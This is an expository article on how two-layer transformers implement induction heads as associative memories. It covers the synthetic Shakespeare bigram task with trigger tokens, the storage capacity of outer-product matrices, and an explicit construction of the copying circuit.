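# Induction heads built from associative memories, and the order in which training forms them

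## The copying rule, the training task and the simplified transformer

An induction head is a circuit that copies from earlier in the same text. It occurs in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. If the text contains "a b" and "a" has just appeared again, the circuit raises the probability that "b" comes next. It needs two attention layers, one feeding the other. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found the circuit in small language models and named it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

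Copying of this sort is a simple case of in-context learning, the use of information that appears in the prompt but not in the weights. Its simplicity makes it possible to ask which weights produce it and how training sets them. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes both in terms of associative memories, which are weight matrices that store pairs of vectors, so that multiplying the matrix by one member of a pair returns the other. In this account, three such matrices make up the copying circuit, and training fills them in order, starting with the one nearest the output and working backwards. A fourth matrix stores general statistics about which token tends to follow which, and training fills it before completing the circuit.

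### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words. In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues each token is a single character, and the vocabulary has $N = 65$ of them. The model holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, its embedding $w_E(z)$, and another vector for each position in the sequence, the positional embedding $p_t$. The vector at position $t$ starts as the sum of the two:

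$$x_t = w_E(z_t) + p_t.$$

Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Since layers only add, the stream at one position can hold the sum of several vectors, such as a token vector, a position vector and an earlier layer's output. A later layer can respond to one of them alone if they point in sufficiently different directions.

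Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions. At position $t$ it forms a query, $W_Q x_t$. For every position $s$ up to and including $t$ it forms a key, $W_K x_s$, and a value, $W_V x_s$. The dot product of the query with a key is an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The layer averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream:

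$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_r)}.$$

Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values and outputs determine what information is passed on. The sum excludes positions after $t$ because they contain the answer. Large models run many of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, but one per layer is enough for copying.

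A feed-forward layer works on each position separately and adds a function of $x_t$ to $x_t$. The last step is the unembedding, which uses a second vector for each token, the output embedding $w_U(j)$. The score of token $j$ as the next token is $w_U(j)^\top x_t$, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

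### Why copying takes two layers

The string "baebcabebdea", an example from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), ends in "a". The most recent earlier "a" is in sixth place and is followed by "b", so the copying rule predicts "b". There is another "a" in second place, followed by "e", but this version of the rule uses only the most recent earlier occurrence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule is an algorithm that applies whatever "a" and "b" are, unlike a table of letter statistics.

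Attention at the final "a" needs to land on the right "b", the one in seventh place. Before any layer has run, the residual stream at seventh place holds the embedding of "b" and the positional embedding of 7, while the stream at the end holds the embeddings of "a" and position 12. A score computed from those two vectors cannot depend on whether this "b" came after an "a", because neither vector contains that information. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, also say that a second layer is needed because the "b" and the later "a" start with no shared information. One layer can easily find the earlier "a" by matching the letter, but it then copies "a" instead of the wanted token one step to the right.

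A first layer can solve this by copying each token onto the next position. The residual stream at the seventh position then holds "b", its position, and a trace of the preceding "a". A second layer can match the final "a" to that trace, attend to the seventh position, and output "b" as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe this as computing the keys from tokens shifted one place back.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether the shifted key is what matters by making each key a learned blend of the current token's key and the previous token's key. Ordinary one-layer models gain little from a long context, but one-layer models with blended keys showed in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Depth therefore matters because a standard transformer uses an earlier layer to put information about the previous token into the key.

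Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can apply the copying rule to every input of length $n$ only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows as $\log n$, as long as the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols.

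The proof uses the transformer to send a message. Alice holds $k$ bits, and Bob holds an index and must name the bit at that index after a single message from Alice. She has to send at least $k$ bits because she doesn't know which one Bob wants. Their inputs form a string in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a "?" before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and a final "?" ends the string. The copying rule applied to that last "?" returns Bob's bit. The output of a single attention head is one sum over positions divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice could therefore send just her part of each sum, which takes roughly as many bits as the dimension times the precision for each head. Since she must send at least $k$ bits, the total over all heads can't be far below $k$.

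### The bigram task

To observe how training forms the circuit, Bietti and colleagues needed text with known positions where copying helps predict the next token. Ordinary writing has such positions, but they are hard to pick out. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2024) gives the example of a text about Harry Potter, where "Kedavra" tends to follow "Avada". The synthetic task deliberately includes such pairs.

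Its base is a bigram chain, in which the probability of each character depends only on the character before it. Bietti and colleagues estimated these probabilities, $\pi_b(j \mid i)$ for character $j$ after character $i$, from the tiny Shakespeare dataset, which its Hugging Face page describes as 40,000 lines from a variety of the plays. These global bigrams are the same in every training sequence, so a model can store them in its weights.

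On top of this, each sequence has $K$ trigger tokens $q_1, \dots, q_K$, and each trigger has an output token $o_k$ that always follows it within that sequence. The probability of character $j$ after character $i$ becomes

$$p(j \mid i) = \begin{cases} \pi_b(j \mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,} \\ 1 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j = o_k, \\ 0 & \text{if } i = q_k \text{ and } j \ne o_k. \end{cases}$$

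The outputs change from one sequence to the next. In most of the experiments they are drawn uniformly at random from all 65 characters, so two triggers may share an output. The triggers are either fixed or random. Fixed triggers are the same characters in every sequence, for instance the $K$ most frequent ones. Random triggers change with each sequence, and common characters are triggers more often than rare ones.

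Suppose the triggers are "a" and "t", and one sequence pairs "a" with "b" and "t" with "s". A stretch of it might read:

`whe tsher abe mabuts in`

The next sequence might pair "a" with "M" and "t" with "o":

`s aMy hito he tor daMe`

Nothing in the first sequence indicates that "s" will follow the first "t". From the second "t" onwards, "s" is certain to follow, but a model can know this only by looking up what followed "t" before. The weights cannot store the answer, because in the next sequence it is "o". After an "h" or an "e", the model can use only the Shakespeare statistics. Copying would be of little use without triggers because, as Wang and Sato point out, a pure bigram chain rarely repeats itself consistently enough for an induction head to emerge.

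Copying accuracy therefore includes only the outputs that follow a trigger's second or later appearance. A model that copied perfectly would get all of them right, at least when it is clear which tokens are triggers.

### One layer against two

Bietti and colleagues first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on this task, with one attention head per layer and standard nonlinear feed-forward layers. It predicted over 99% of the repeated outputs correctly with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer model got around 55% right.

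As expected, the first-layer head of the two-layer model always attended to the previous token, and the second-layer head attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. The second-layer head did this only for the characters used as triggers in training when the triggers were fixed, but for any repeated character when they were random. In the random case, the model must then determine whether the retrieved character or the Shakespeare statistics give the better prediction.

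The theorem on one-layer transformers does not by itself explain the 55%. With one head, 128 dimensions and sequences of 256 characters, the product in the theorem already exceeds the sequence length at a precision of three bits, so the theorem does not clearly rule out a one-layer solution. In the experiment, training did not find one. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the gap is related to three-way interactions, which a single attention layer represents badly. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a single head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it scores the first word against the second and the first against the third, but never all three together. Copying also involves three tokens: the current trigger, its earlier copy, and the output beside that copy.

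Still, 55% is far above the 1 in 65 expected from random guessing. This is probably because output tokens appear in their own sequence more often than the Shakespeare statistics predict, so a model that assigns higher probability to over-represented characters will often predict the right one without having located the trigger.

### The simplified model

In an ordinary transformer, it is hard to tell what any one matrix has learned. The embeddings change during training, so the vectors a matrix acts on change too, and several matrices affect the output only through their product. Bietti and colleagues therefore built a smaller model in which most parts stay fixed during training. It has two attention layers with one head each and a single feed-forward layer at the end, and it omits layer normalisation, the rescaling step that stabilises training in larger models. The table lists how they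 treated each remaining part; the superscript gives the layer.

| Part | Function | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| $w_E$, $w_U$, $p_t$ | token, output and positional embeddings | random, frozen |
| $W_Q^1$, $W_Q^2$ | queries | identity matrix |
| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ | value and output of the first layer | random, frozen |
| $W_V^2$ | value of the second layer | random, frozen |
| $W_K^1$ | previous-token memory | trained |
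| $W_K^2$ | matching memory | trained |
| $W_O^2$ | output memory | trained |
| $W_F$ | bigram memory (feed-forward layer) | trained |

Written out, with $x_t$ the sum of token and positional embedding as before, the whole model is

$$x_t^{(1)} = x_t + W_O^1 W_V^1 \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}^{1}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts}^{1} \propto \exp\!\big(x_t^\top W_K^1\, x_s\big),$$

$$x_t^{(2)} = x_t^{(1)} + W_O^2 W_V^2 \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}^{2}\, x_s^{(1)}, \qquad \alpha_{ts}^{2} \propto \exp\!\big(x_t^{(1)\top} W_K^2\, x_s^{(1)}\big),$$

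$$\text{score of } j \text{ at position } t = w_U(j)^\top \big(x_t^{(2)} + W_F\, x_t^{(2)}\big).$$

Freezing the embeddings gives every token and position a known vector that stays the same throughout training, so one can test a matrix against these vectors at any point. It also avoids the separate and harder problem of how networks learn good embeddings. The vectors' entries are Gaussian random numbers with variance $1/d$, so the vectors have length close to 1 and are nearly orthogonal, with dot products of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 when $d = 128$.

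Setting the query matrices to the identity removes a redundancy. Attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so many pairs of matrices give the same scores. With $W_Q = I$, the score is $x_t^\top W_K\, x_s$, with the query on the left and the key on the right, and a single matrix in each layer determines where attention goes. Bietti and colleagues note that fixing $W_Q$ changes the path gradient descent takes.

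The frozen value and output matrices perform remapping. Multiplying an embedding by a fixed random matrix produces a new vector of about the same length, nearly orthogonal to the original and to all the other embeddings. When the first layer copies "a" onto the following "b", it adds $W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(a)$, which the second layer can distinguish from the plain $w_E(a)$ at a position where "a" itself stands. Any random matrix works for this purpose, so the matrices don't need to be trained.

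That argument does not extend to $W_O^2$. The second layer retrieves a token in remapped form, $W_V^2 w_E(b)$, and $W_O^2$ must map this to the output embedding $w_U(b)$ for the model to predict "b". A random matrix would send it in an arbitrary direction. The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ also needs training, because it is the natural place to store the global bigrams. Its input contains the current token's embedding, which is all a bigram prediction requires. An ordinary transformer would have a nonlinear network in place of $W_F$, but a single matrix can be read in the same way as the other three.

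At $d = 128$, the four trained matrices hold 16,384 numbers each. Bietti and colleagues trained them by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, on batches of 512 newly generated sequences of 256 characters. They measured loss and accuracy on each batch before using it for an update, so every reported figure is for sequences the model had not yet trained on.

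## How a weight matrix stores pairs of vectors

Each trained matrix in the simplified model is used to compute a score from two vectors. An attention score uses a query and a key, and a next-token score uses an output embedding and the contents of the residual stream. Training has to find a matrix that gives high scores to certain pairs of vectors and low scores to all the others.

### Sums of outer products

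The outer product $v u^\top$ of two vectors is a $d \times d$ matrix. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives $v\,(u^\top x)$, which is $v$ scaled by the dot product of $u$ and $x$. If $x$ equals $u$ and has length 1, the result is $v$. If $x$ is orthogonal to $u$, the result is zero. An associative memory adds up many such matrices, each with its own weight:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top.$$

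To find out how strongly $W$ links input $u_i$ to output $v_j$, multiply by one on each side:

$$v_j^\top W u_i = \sum_{k,l} \alpha_{kl}\, (v_j^\top v_l)(u_k^\top u_i).$$

If the inputs have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, and the same holds for the outputs, every term except one is zero and the score is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. If the vectors are only nearly orthogonal, the score is $\alpha_{ij}$ plus a small remainder. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace this construction to Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972.

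### Why random vectors are nearly orthogonal

A 128-dimensional space can contain at most 128 mutually orthogonal vectors. The simplified model has 65 token embeddings, 65 output embeddings and 256 positional embeddings, and remapping creates more vectors. Near-orthogonality is much easier to get, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

Two independent vectors whose entries have mean zero and variance $1/d$ are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is large. Their dot product is a sum of $d$ products, each with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$. Positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum has variance $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 128$ that is 0.09, which puts the two vectors about five degrees from a right angle. The squared length of a vector is also a sum of $d$ terms, but these are squares and cannot cancel. They add up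 to about 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 0.125 at $d = 128$.

Remapping works for the same reason. Let $R$ be a matrix with random entries of variance $1/d$. Each coordinate of $Rx$ combines the entries of one row of $R$, so it has mean zero and variance $\|x\|^2/d$. $Rx$ therefore looks like a new random vector of about the same length as $x$. Its overlap with $x$, or with any vector chosen independently of $R$, is again about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for vectors of length 1. $R$ also roughly preserves dot products, so two different tokens are still nearly orthogonal after remapping. Bietti and colleagues point out that a random key-query matrix also gives every pair of positions a score near zero, so attention is almost uniform before training.

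### Sixty-five pairs in 128 dimensions

Suppose a matrix with $d = 128$ stores one pair for each of the 65 characters, all with weight 1, so that $W = \sum_k v_k u_k^\top$. Multiplying by $u_i$ gives the correct output the score

$$v_i^\top W u_i = \|v_i\|^2 \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} (v_i^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i).$$

The leading term is about 1, and the sum is cross-talk from the 64 other pairs. Each term in the sum is a product of two overlaps of about 0.09, so its size is about 0.008. Because the signs are random, the 64 terms add up to only about 0.06. The vectors also vary in length, and the two effects together give the correct score a spread of 0.19 around 1.

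A wrong output $v_j$ gets the score

$$v_j^\top W u_i = (v_j^\top v_i)\|u_i\|^2 + \|v_j\|^2 (u_j^\top u_i) + \sum_{k \ne i,j} (v_j^\top v_k)(u_k^\top u_i),$$

which averages zero. With $n$ stored pairs its variance is about $2/d + n/d^2$. Here that is $0.0156 + 0.0040$, for a spread of 0.14. Most of this noise has nothing to do with how many pairs the matrix holds. It is there because $v_j$ happens to resemble the correct output a little, or $u_j$ happens to resemble the input.

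Recall succeeds if the correct output scores higher than all 64 others. The largest of 64 random scores with a spread of 0.14 is typically about 0.33. Even a correct score two spreads below average, at 0.62, is well above that, so the matrix can recall all 65 pairs for nearly every random draw of the embeddings.

The correct output can have the highest score and still get a low probability. In a softmax, a score of 1 against 64 scores near 0 gives a probability of only about 0.04. Multiplying $W$ by 10 raises that probability to about 0.99 without changing the ranking of the scores.

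### How many pairs fit

Adding pairs increases the cross-talk, and it also increases the number of wrong outputs that might come out on top by chance. For $d = 128$ and equal weights, treating the scores as Gaussian gives these values:

| Stored pairs | Correct score | Spread of a wrong score | Typical largest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 ± 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 350 | 1 ± 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
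| 1,160 | 1 ± 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | 1 ± 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.84 |

Recall fails gradually as the matrix stores more pairs. At 350 pairs, a few inputs return the wrong output. At 1,160, about half do, and at 4,000, most do.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the plain sum of outer products recalls all $n$ pairs with high probability once $d^2$ exceeds $n$ times a power of $\log n$. Since the matrix has $d^2$ weights, it can store as many pairs as it has weights, up to logarithmic factors, whereas exactly orthogonal vectors would limit it to $d$ pairs. No other way of storing the pairs could do much better, because a table that assigns each of $n$ inputs one of $M$ outputs at random contains $n \log M$ bits, and the weights have to hold them all. Nichani and colleagues also trained matrices of different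 sizes and measured the largest $n$ at which recall was at least 99%. For this $n$, $n \log n$ grew in proportion to $d^2$.

The theorem requires each input to have its own output. If $n$ inputs share $M$ outputs, then about $n/M$ of the stored pairs contain any given wrong output $v_j$. Their cross-talk lacks the second small factor $v_j^\top v_k$, so its variance is $n/(Md)$ instead of $n/d^2$. With only a few outputs, recall therefore fails when $n$ is of order $d$.

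Barnfield and colleagues found the exact constants for large $d$. Cross-talk has a spread of $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $n$ Gaussian scores with that spread is about $\sqrt{2 n \log n}/d$. This equals a typical correct score of about 1 when $d^2 = 2 n \log n$. Recalling every pair with the plain sum requires a larger $d$, because the correct scores also vary and the lowest falls about $\sqrt{2 n \log n}/d$ below 1. The two deviations together must be less than 1, which gives $d^2 > 8 n \log n$.

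Other matrices can avoid the stricter condition by strengthening the pairs whose lead is too small. Barnfield and colleagues build one that stores the plain sum in most of its coordinates and reserves a small block for these pairs. It recalls every pair whenever $d^2$ exceeds $2 n \log n$ by a fixed proportion, and they proved that no matrix can do so below this threshold. At $d = 128$, the two formulas give about 350 pairs for the plain sum and 1,160 for the best possible matrix.

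Both numbers are rough at this size. The formulas leave out the $2/d$ part of the noise, which is why a plain sum of 350 pairs still loses a few. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reports simulations in which matrices trained on the cross-entropy loss did better than the formula predicts for the best possible matrix. It also compares their scores with those of the plain sum. Wrong scores followed the same bell curve at every load, but training changed the correct scores, which lay close together just above the largest wrong ones. The matrix therefore used no weight to raise some pairs' scores higher than necessary.

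### Gradient descent produces the same kind of matrix

Nothing so far explains why training should arrive at a sum of outer products. Bietti and colleagues show that with fixed embeddings it could hardly arrive at anything else. Consider a single matrix that predicts $y$ from one token $z$ by giving each candidate $k$ the score $\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\xi_y + \log \sum_k e^{\xi_k}.$$

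Its derivative with respect to $\xi_k$ is $\hat p_W(k \mid z) - \mathbb{1}\{y = k\}$, where $\hat p_W$ is the model's probability and the last term is 1 if $k$ is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top$. Multiplying the two and averaging over the data gives their Lemma 1:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_z p(z) \sum_k \big(\hat p_W(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top.$$

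The gradient is itself an associative memory, and its weights are the prediction errors. Gradient descent subtracts it, so a pair gains weight if the model underestimates it and loses weight if the model overestimates it. However many steps training takes, the matrix has the form

$$W = \sum_{z,k} \alpha_{zk}\, w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top + c\, W_0.$$

Here $W_0$ is the random starting matrix, whose scores are only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its coefficient $c$ stays at 1 unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

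Suppose "u" always follows "q", and training starts from $W = 0$. The model gives each of the 65 characters a probability of 0.015 after "q", so its error is $-0.985$ for "u" and $+0.015$ for every other character. One step therefore adds 0.985 of the pair (q, u) and subtracts 0.015 of every other pair that begins with "q", with both amounts multiplied by the step size and the frequency of "q".

As the probability of "u" approaches 1, the updates shrink. If the correct score exceeds the others by $m$, the remaining error is of order $e^{-m}$, so $m$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (2024) establishes this growth rate for matrices with more capacity than they need. It also shows that unequal token frequencies and overlapping embeddings can make training oscillate temporarily, especially with large step sizes.

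The loss in Lemma 1 is convex in $W$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With 65 tokens in 128 dimensions, the random embeddings are also linearly independent, so the gradient is zero only if every error is zero. Training can then remove all the cross-talk by giving wrong pairs the small positive or negative weights that cancel it.

Training stores frequent tokens first because each term in the gradient carries the factor $p(z)$. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many pairs a single step can store when the $i$-th most common pair has a frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a > 1$. After one step from zero, a pair's weight is roughly proportional to its frequency. The most common pair then adds noise of about $p_1/\sqrt{d}$ to every lookup, and the weight of pair $i$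 exceeds this noise only if $i^{-a} > d^{-1/2}$, or $i < d^{1/(2a)}$. For $a = 1.5$ and $d = 128$, that is about five pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Later steps store rarer pairs because the errors on common ones have shrunk. In a simplified version of the dynamics, Kim and colleagues found that the number of stored pairs eventually approaches the $d^2$ limit.

### When the input is a sum of vectors

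Lemma 1 assumes that the input is a single embedding, but in a transformer it is usually a superposition, the sum of the vectors that the residual stream holds at one position. Because the memory is linear, $W(x + x') = Wx + Wx'$, so each stored input in the sum retrieves its paired output, and a vector that matches no stored input adds only noise.

Learning from one is less obviously safe. Every update multiplies an output embedding by the whole input, including the parts that are useless for the prediction. Bietti and colleagues address this in their Lemma 2, which concerns the population gradient, the gradient averaged over the entire data distribution. For a general input vector $x$ the same calculation as before gives

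$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k w_U(k)\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_W(k \mid x) - \mathbb{1}\{y = k\})\, x\big]^\top.$$

The part with $\mathbb{1}\{y = k\}$ keeps only the examples whose answer is $k$, so it equals $p(y = k)$ times the average input among those examples. Writing that average as $\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k]$ turns the gradient into

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k p(y = k)\, w_U(k)\, (\hat\mu_k - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad \hat\mu_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat p_W(k \mid x)\, x]}{p(y = k)}.$$

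The vector $\hat\mu_k$ is a similar average, but it weights each input by the probability that the model gives to $k$. If all answers are equally common and training starts from zero, the model gives every answer the same probability, so $\hat\mu_k$ is the average of all inputs. The first step then links $w_U(k)$ to the difference between the average input when the answer is $k$ and the average input overall. Any part of the input whose average does not depend on the answer cancels.

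Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the model has to name a token while ignoring its position. The input is $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where $y$ is one of $N$ equally likely tokens and $t$ is a random position that has nothing to do with $y$. Let $\bar w_E$ be the average token embedding and $\bar p$ the average positional embedding. Then

$$\mu_k = w_E(k) + \bar p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x] = \bar w_E + \bar p.$$

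Subtracting removes $\bar p$, so one step of size $\eta$ from $W = 0$ gives

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_k w_U(k)\, \big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big)^\top.$$

This matrix contains no positional embeddings, although every input included one. When the vectors are close enough to orthogonal, the correct token scores about $\eta/N$ and each of the others about $-\eta/N^2$, so after one step the classifier ranks the correct token first regardless of its position.

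At $d = 128$ and $N = 65$, the position still has a small effect at lookup because $p_t$ overlaps slightly with every token embedding. With the correct score taken as 1, this overlap raises the spread of the wrong scores from 0.14 to about 0.18. The largest of the 64 wrong scores is then about 0.4, so recall still works.

The cancellation is exact only with unlimited data. If the training data contains only 100 examples of a token, the average of their positional embeddings differs from $\bar p$ by a vector of length about 0.1, and the step stores this chance difference along with the token. Bietti and colleagues left the theory for finite samples and finite dimension to later work. The lemma also relies only on averages, so if a useless vector tends to appear with a particular answer, its conditional average differs from its overall average and the first step stores it as it would a useful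 one.

### What a linear memory cannot do with a set

A linear memory cannot store a separate output for a set of tokens. It maps the input $u_i + u_j$ to $W u_i + W u_j$, which is determined by its outputs for the individual tokens.

Sometimes adding the two results is enough. Nichani and colleagues consider questions such as the capital of France, where the answer depends on a subject and a relation. The matrix can map "France" to the sum of all stored answers about France, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Paris is in both sums and gets a score of 2, while every other answer gets at most 1. This requires a larger dimension, because each lookup returns many answers and their noise adds up.

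Other rules are impossible however large $d$ is. Suppose the output should be $v_1$ for the sets {a, x} and {b, y}, and $v_2$ for {a, y} and {b, x}. Let $D(t)$ be the amount token $t$ adds to the score of $v_1$ minus the amount it adds to the score of $v_2$. The rule requires $D(a) + D(x)$ and $D(b) + D(y)$ to be positive, and $D(a) + D(y)$ and $D(b) + D(x)$ to be negative. No matrix can satisfy all four conditions, because each pair of sums adds up to $D(a) + D(b) + D(x) + D(y)$, which would have to be both positive and negative.

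A nonlinear feed-forward layer can respond to a set of tokens only when all of them are present. In the layer Bietti and colleagues describe, each hidden unit detects a particular set. For {a, x}, the unit takes the dot product of the input with $u_a + u_x$, which is about 2 if both tokens are present, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Subtracting 1.5 and replacing negative results with zero leaves a signal only for the complete set, and the unit can map this signal to any output vector. Copying doesn't need this test, because each of its three memories has to respond to only one vector in the sum.

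## How three memories together produce copying

Bietti and colleagues give an explicit setting of the four trainable matrices that solves the bigram task. Three of the matrices do the copying:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, \big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)^\top, \qquad W_O^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\, \big(W_V^2 w_E(k)\big)^\top.$$

Each is a sum of outer products, with weight 1 on every pair. In the two attention matrices, the left vector belongs to the query and the right vector to the key. The previous-token memory $W_K^1$ pairs each position with the one before it. The matching memory $W_K^2$ pairs a token with the remapped copy of it that the first layer writes at the following token. $Q$ is the set of possible trigger tokens. The output memory $W_O^2$ maps the remapped token that the second layer retrieves to that token's output embedding.

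The fourth matrix, the bigram memory, stores the Shakespeare statistics:

$$W_F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top.$$

When the current token is $i$, this gives each token $j$ the score $\log \pi_b(j \mid i)$. The final softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns them back into the probabilities $\pi_b(j \mid i)$. If $j$ never follows $i$ in Shakespeare, the probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the model could never predict $j$ after $i$, even by copying. Wang and Sato therefore replace the zero probabilities with a small positive number. They also show that a feed-forward layer can hold the same table. The layer needs one hidden unit for each character $i$, with incoming weights that detect $w_E(i)$ and outgoing weights that hold the log-probabilities for what follows $i$.

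### From the first "a" to the prediction of "b"

Suppose that "a" is again paired with "b" and "t" with "s", and that a sequence begins:

`whe tsher abe ma`

The first "a" is at position 11, its "b" is at position 12, and the second "a" is at position 16, where the model should predict "b". To keep the trace simple, we assume for now that all embeddings are exactly orthogonal and that attention goes entirely to the position with the highest score. We write $\Phi_1$ for $W_O^1 W_V^1$, the remapping in the first layer.

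At position 12 the stream starts as $w_E(b) + p_{12}$. Its first-layer score for an earlier position $s$ is

$$x_{12}^\top W_K^1\, x_s = \sum_{t} \big(x_{12}^\top p_t\big)\big(p_{t-1}^\top x_s\big).$$

The first factor is zero except at $t = 12$, and the second factor is then zero except at $s = 11$. So attention goes to position 11, and the layer adds the full contents of that position to position 12, remapped as $\Phi_1 w_E(a) + \Phi_1 p_{11}$. The same step adds the remapped "m" from position 15 to position 16.

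In the second layer, the score that position 16 gives to position $s$ is

$$x_{16}^{(1)\top} W_K^2\, x_s^{(1)} = \sum_{k \in Q} \big(x_{16}^{(1)\top} w_E(k)\big)\big((\Phi_1 w_E(k))^\top x_s^{(1)}\big).$$

The first factor is nonzero only for $k = a$, and the second is then nonzero only at position 12, where the stream holds $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$. The layer retrieves the whole stream from that position, multiplied by $W_V^2$. The output memory has a stored pair for only one of the four vectors in the result, $W_V^2 w_E(b)$, and returns $w_U(b)$. The bigram memory then adds the scores for what usually follows "a".

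| | Position 12, "b" | Position 16, second "a" |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $w_E(b) + p_{12}$ | $w_E(a) + p_{16}$ |
| First layer adds | $\Phi_1 w_E(a) + \Phi_1 p_{11}$ | $\Phi_1 w_E(m) + \Phi_1 p_{15}$ |
| Second layer adds | (not used for this prediction) | $w_U(b)$ |
| Feed-forward layer adds | (not used for this prediction) | $\sum_j \log \pi_b(j \mid a)\, w_U(j)$ |

Nothing ever deletes a vector from the stream. Each memory ignores most of its input simply because it has no stored pair for it.

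| Memory | Vectors it responds to | Vectors present without effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $p_{12}$ (query), $p_{11}$ (key) | $w_E(b)$ (query), $w_E(a)$ (key) |
| Matching | $w_E(a)$ (query), $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$ (key) | $p_{16}$, $\Phi_1 w_E(m)$, $\Phi_1 p_{15}$ (query); $w_E(b)$, $p_{12}$, $\Phi_1 p_{11}$ (key) |
| Output | $W_V^2 w_E(b)$ | $W_V^2$ times $p_{12}$, $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$ and $\Phi_1 p_{11}$ |
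| Bigram | $w_E(a)$ | $p_{16}$, $\Phi_1 w_E(m)$, $\Phi_1 p_{15}$, $w_U(b)$ |

The copied "b" and the stored statistics are both represented as multiples of output embeddings, so the model adds their scores. With fixed triggers, Bietti and colleagues avoid conflict between the two by leaving the triggers out of the sum for $W_F$, so that only the copied token affects the prediction after a trigger.

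At a third or fourth "a", the matching memory gives the same score to every position that follows an earlier "a". This is harmless in the bigram task, because all those positions hold "b". Wang and Sato show that when the followers differ, as they can in other texts, each gets a copying score proportional to how often it has followed "a". In "baebcabebdea", "a" is followed once by "e" and once by "b", so the construction gives them equal scores, whereas a rule that copies only what followed the most recent earlier "a" would choose "b".

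### Why the first layer remaps what it copies

Remapping lets the circuit distinguish a preceding "a" from "a" itself, and without it the circuit would fail. Suppose $\Phi_1$ were the identity matrix, so that the first layer added a plain copy of the previous token. The matching memory would become $\sum_k w_E(k)\, w_E(k)^\top$, which gives a high score to any two positions that share a token vector, whether it stands for the current token or the previous one. Position 16 would hold $w_E(a)$ and $w_E(m)$. Position 11, which holds the first "a", and position 12 each share one of these vectors, so both would score 1. Position 16 shares both vectors with itself and would score 2, so with sharp attention the second-layer head would attend to its own position. The output memory would then return $w_U(a) + w_U(m)$, which contributes nothing to "b".

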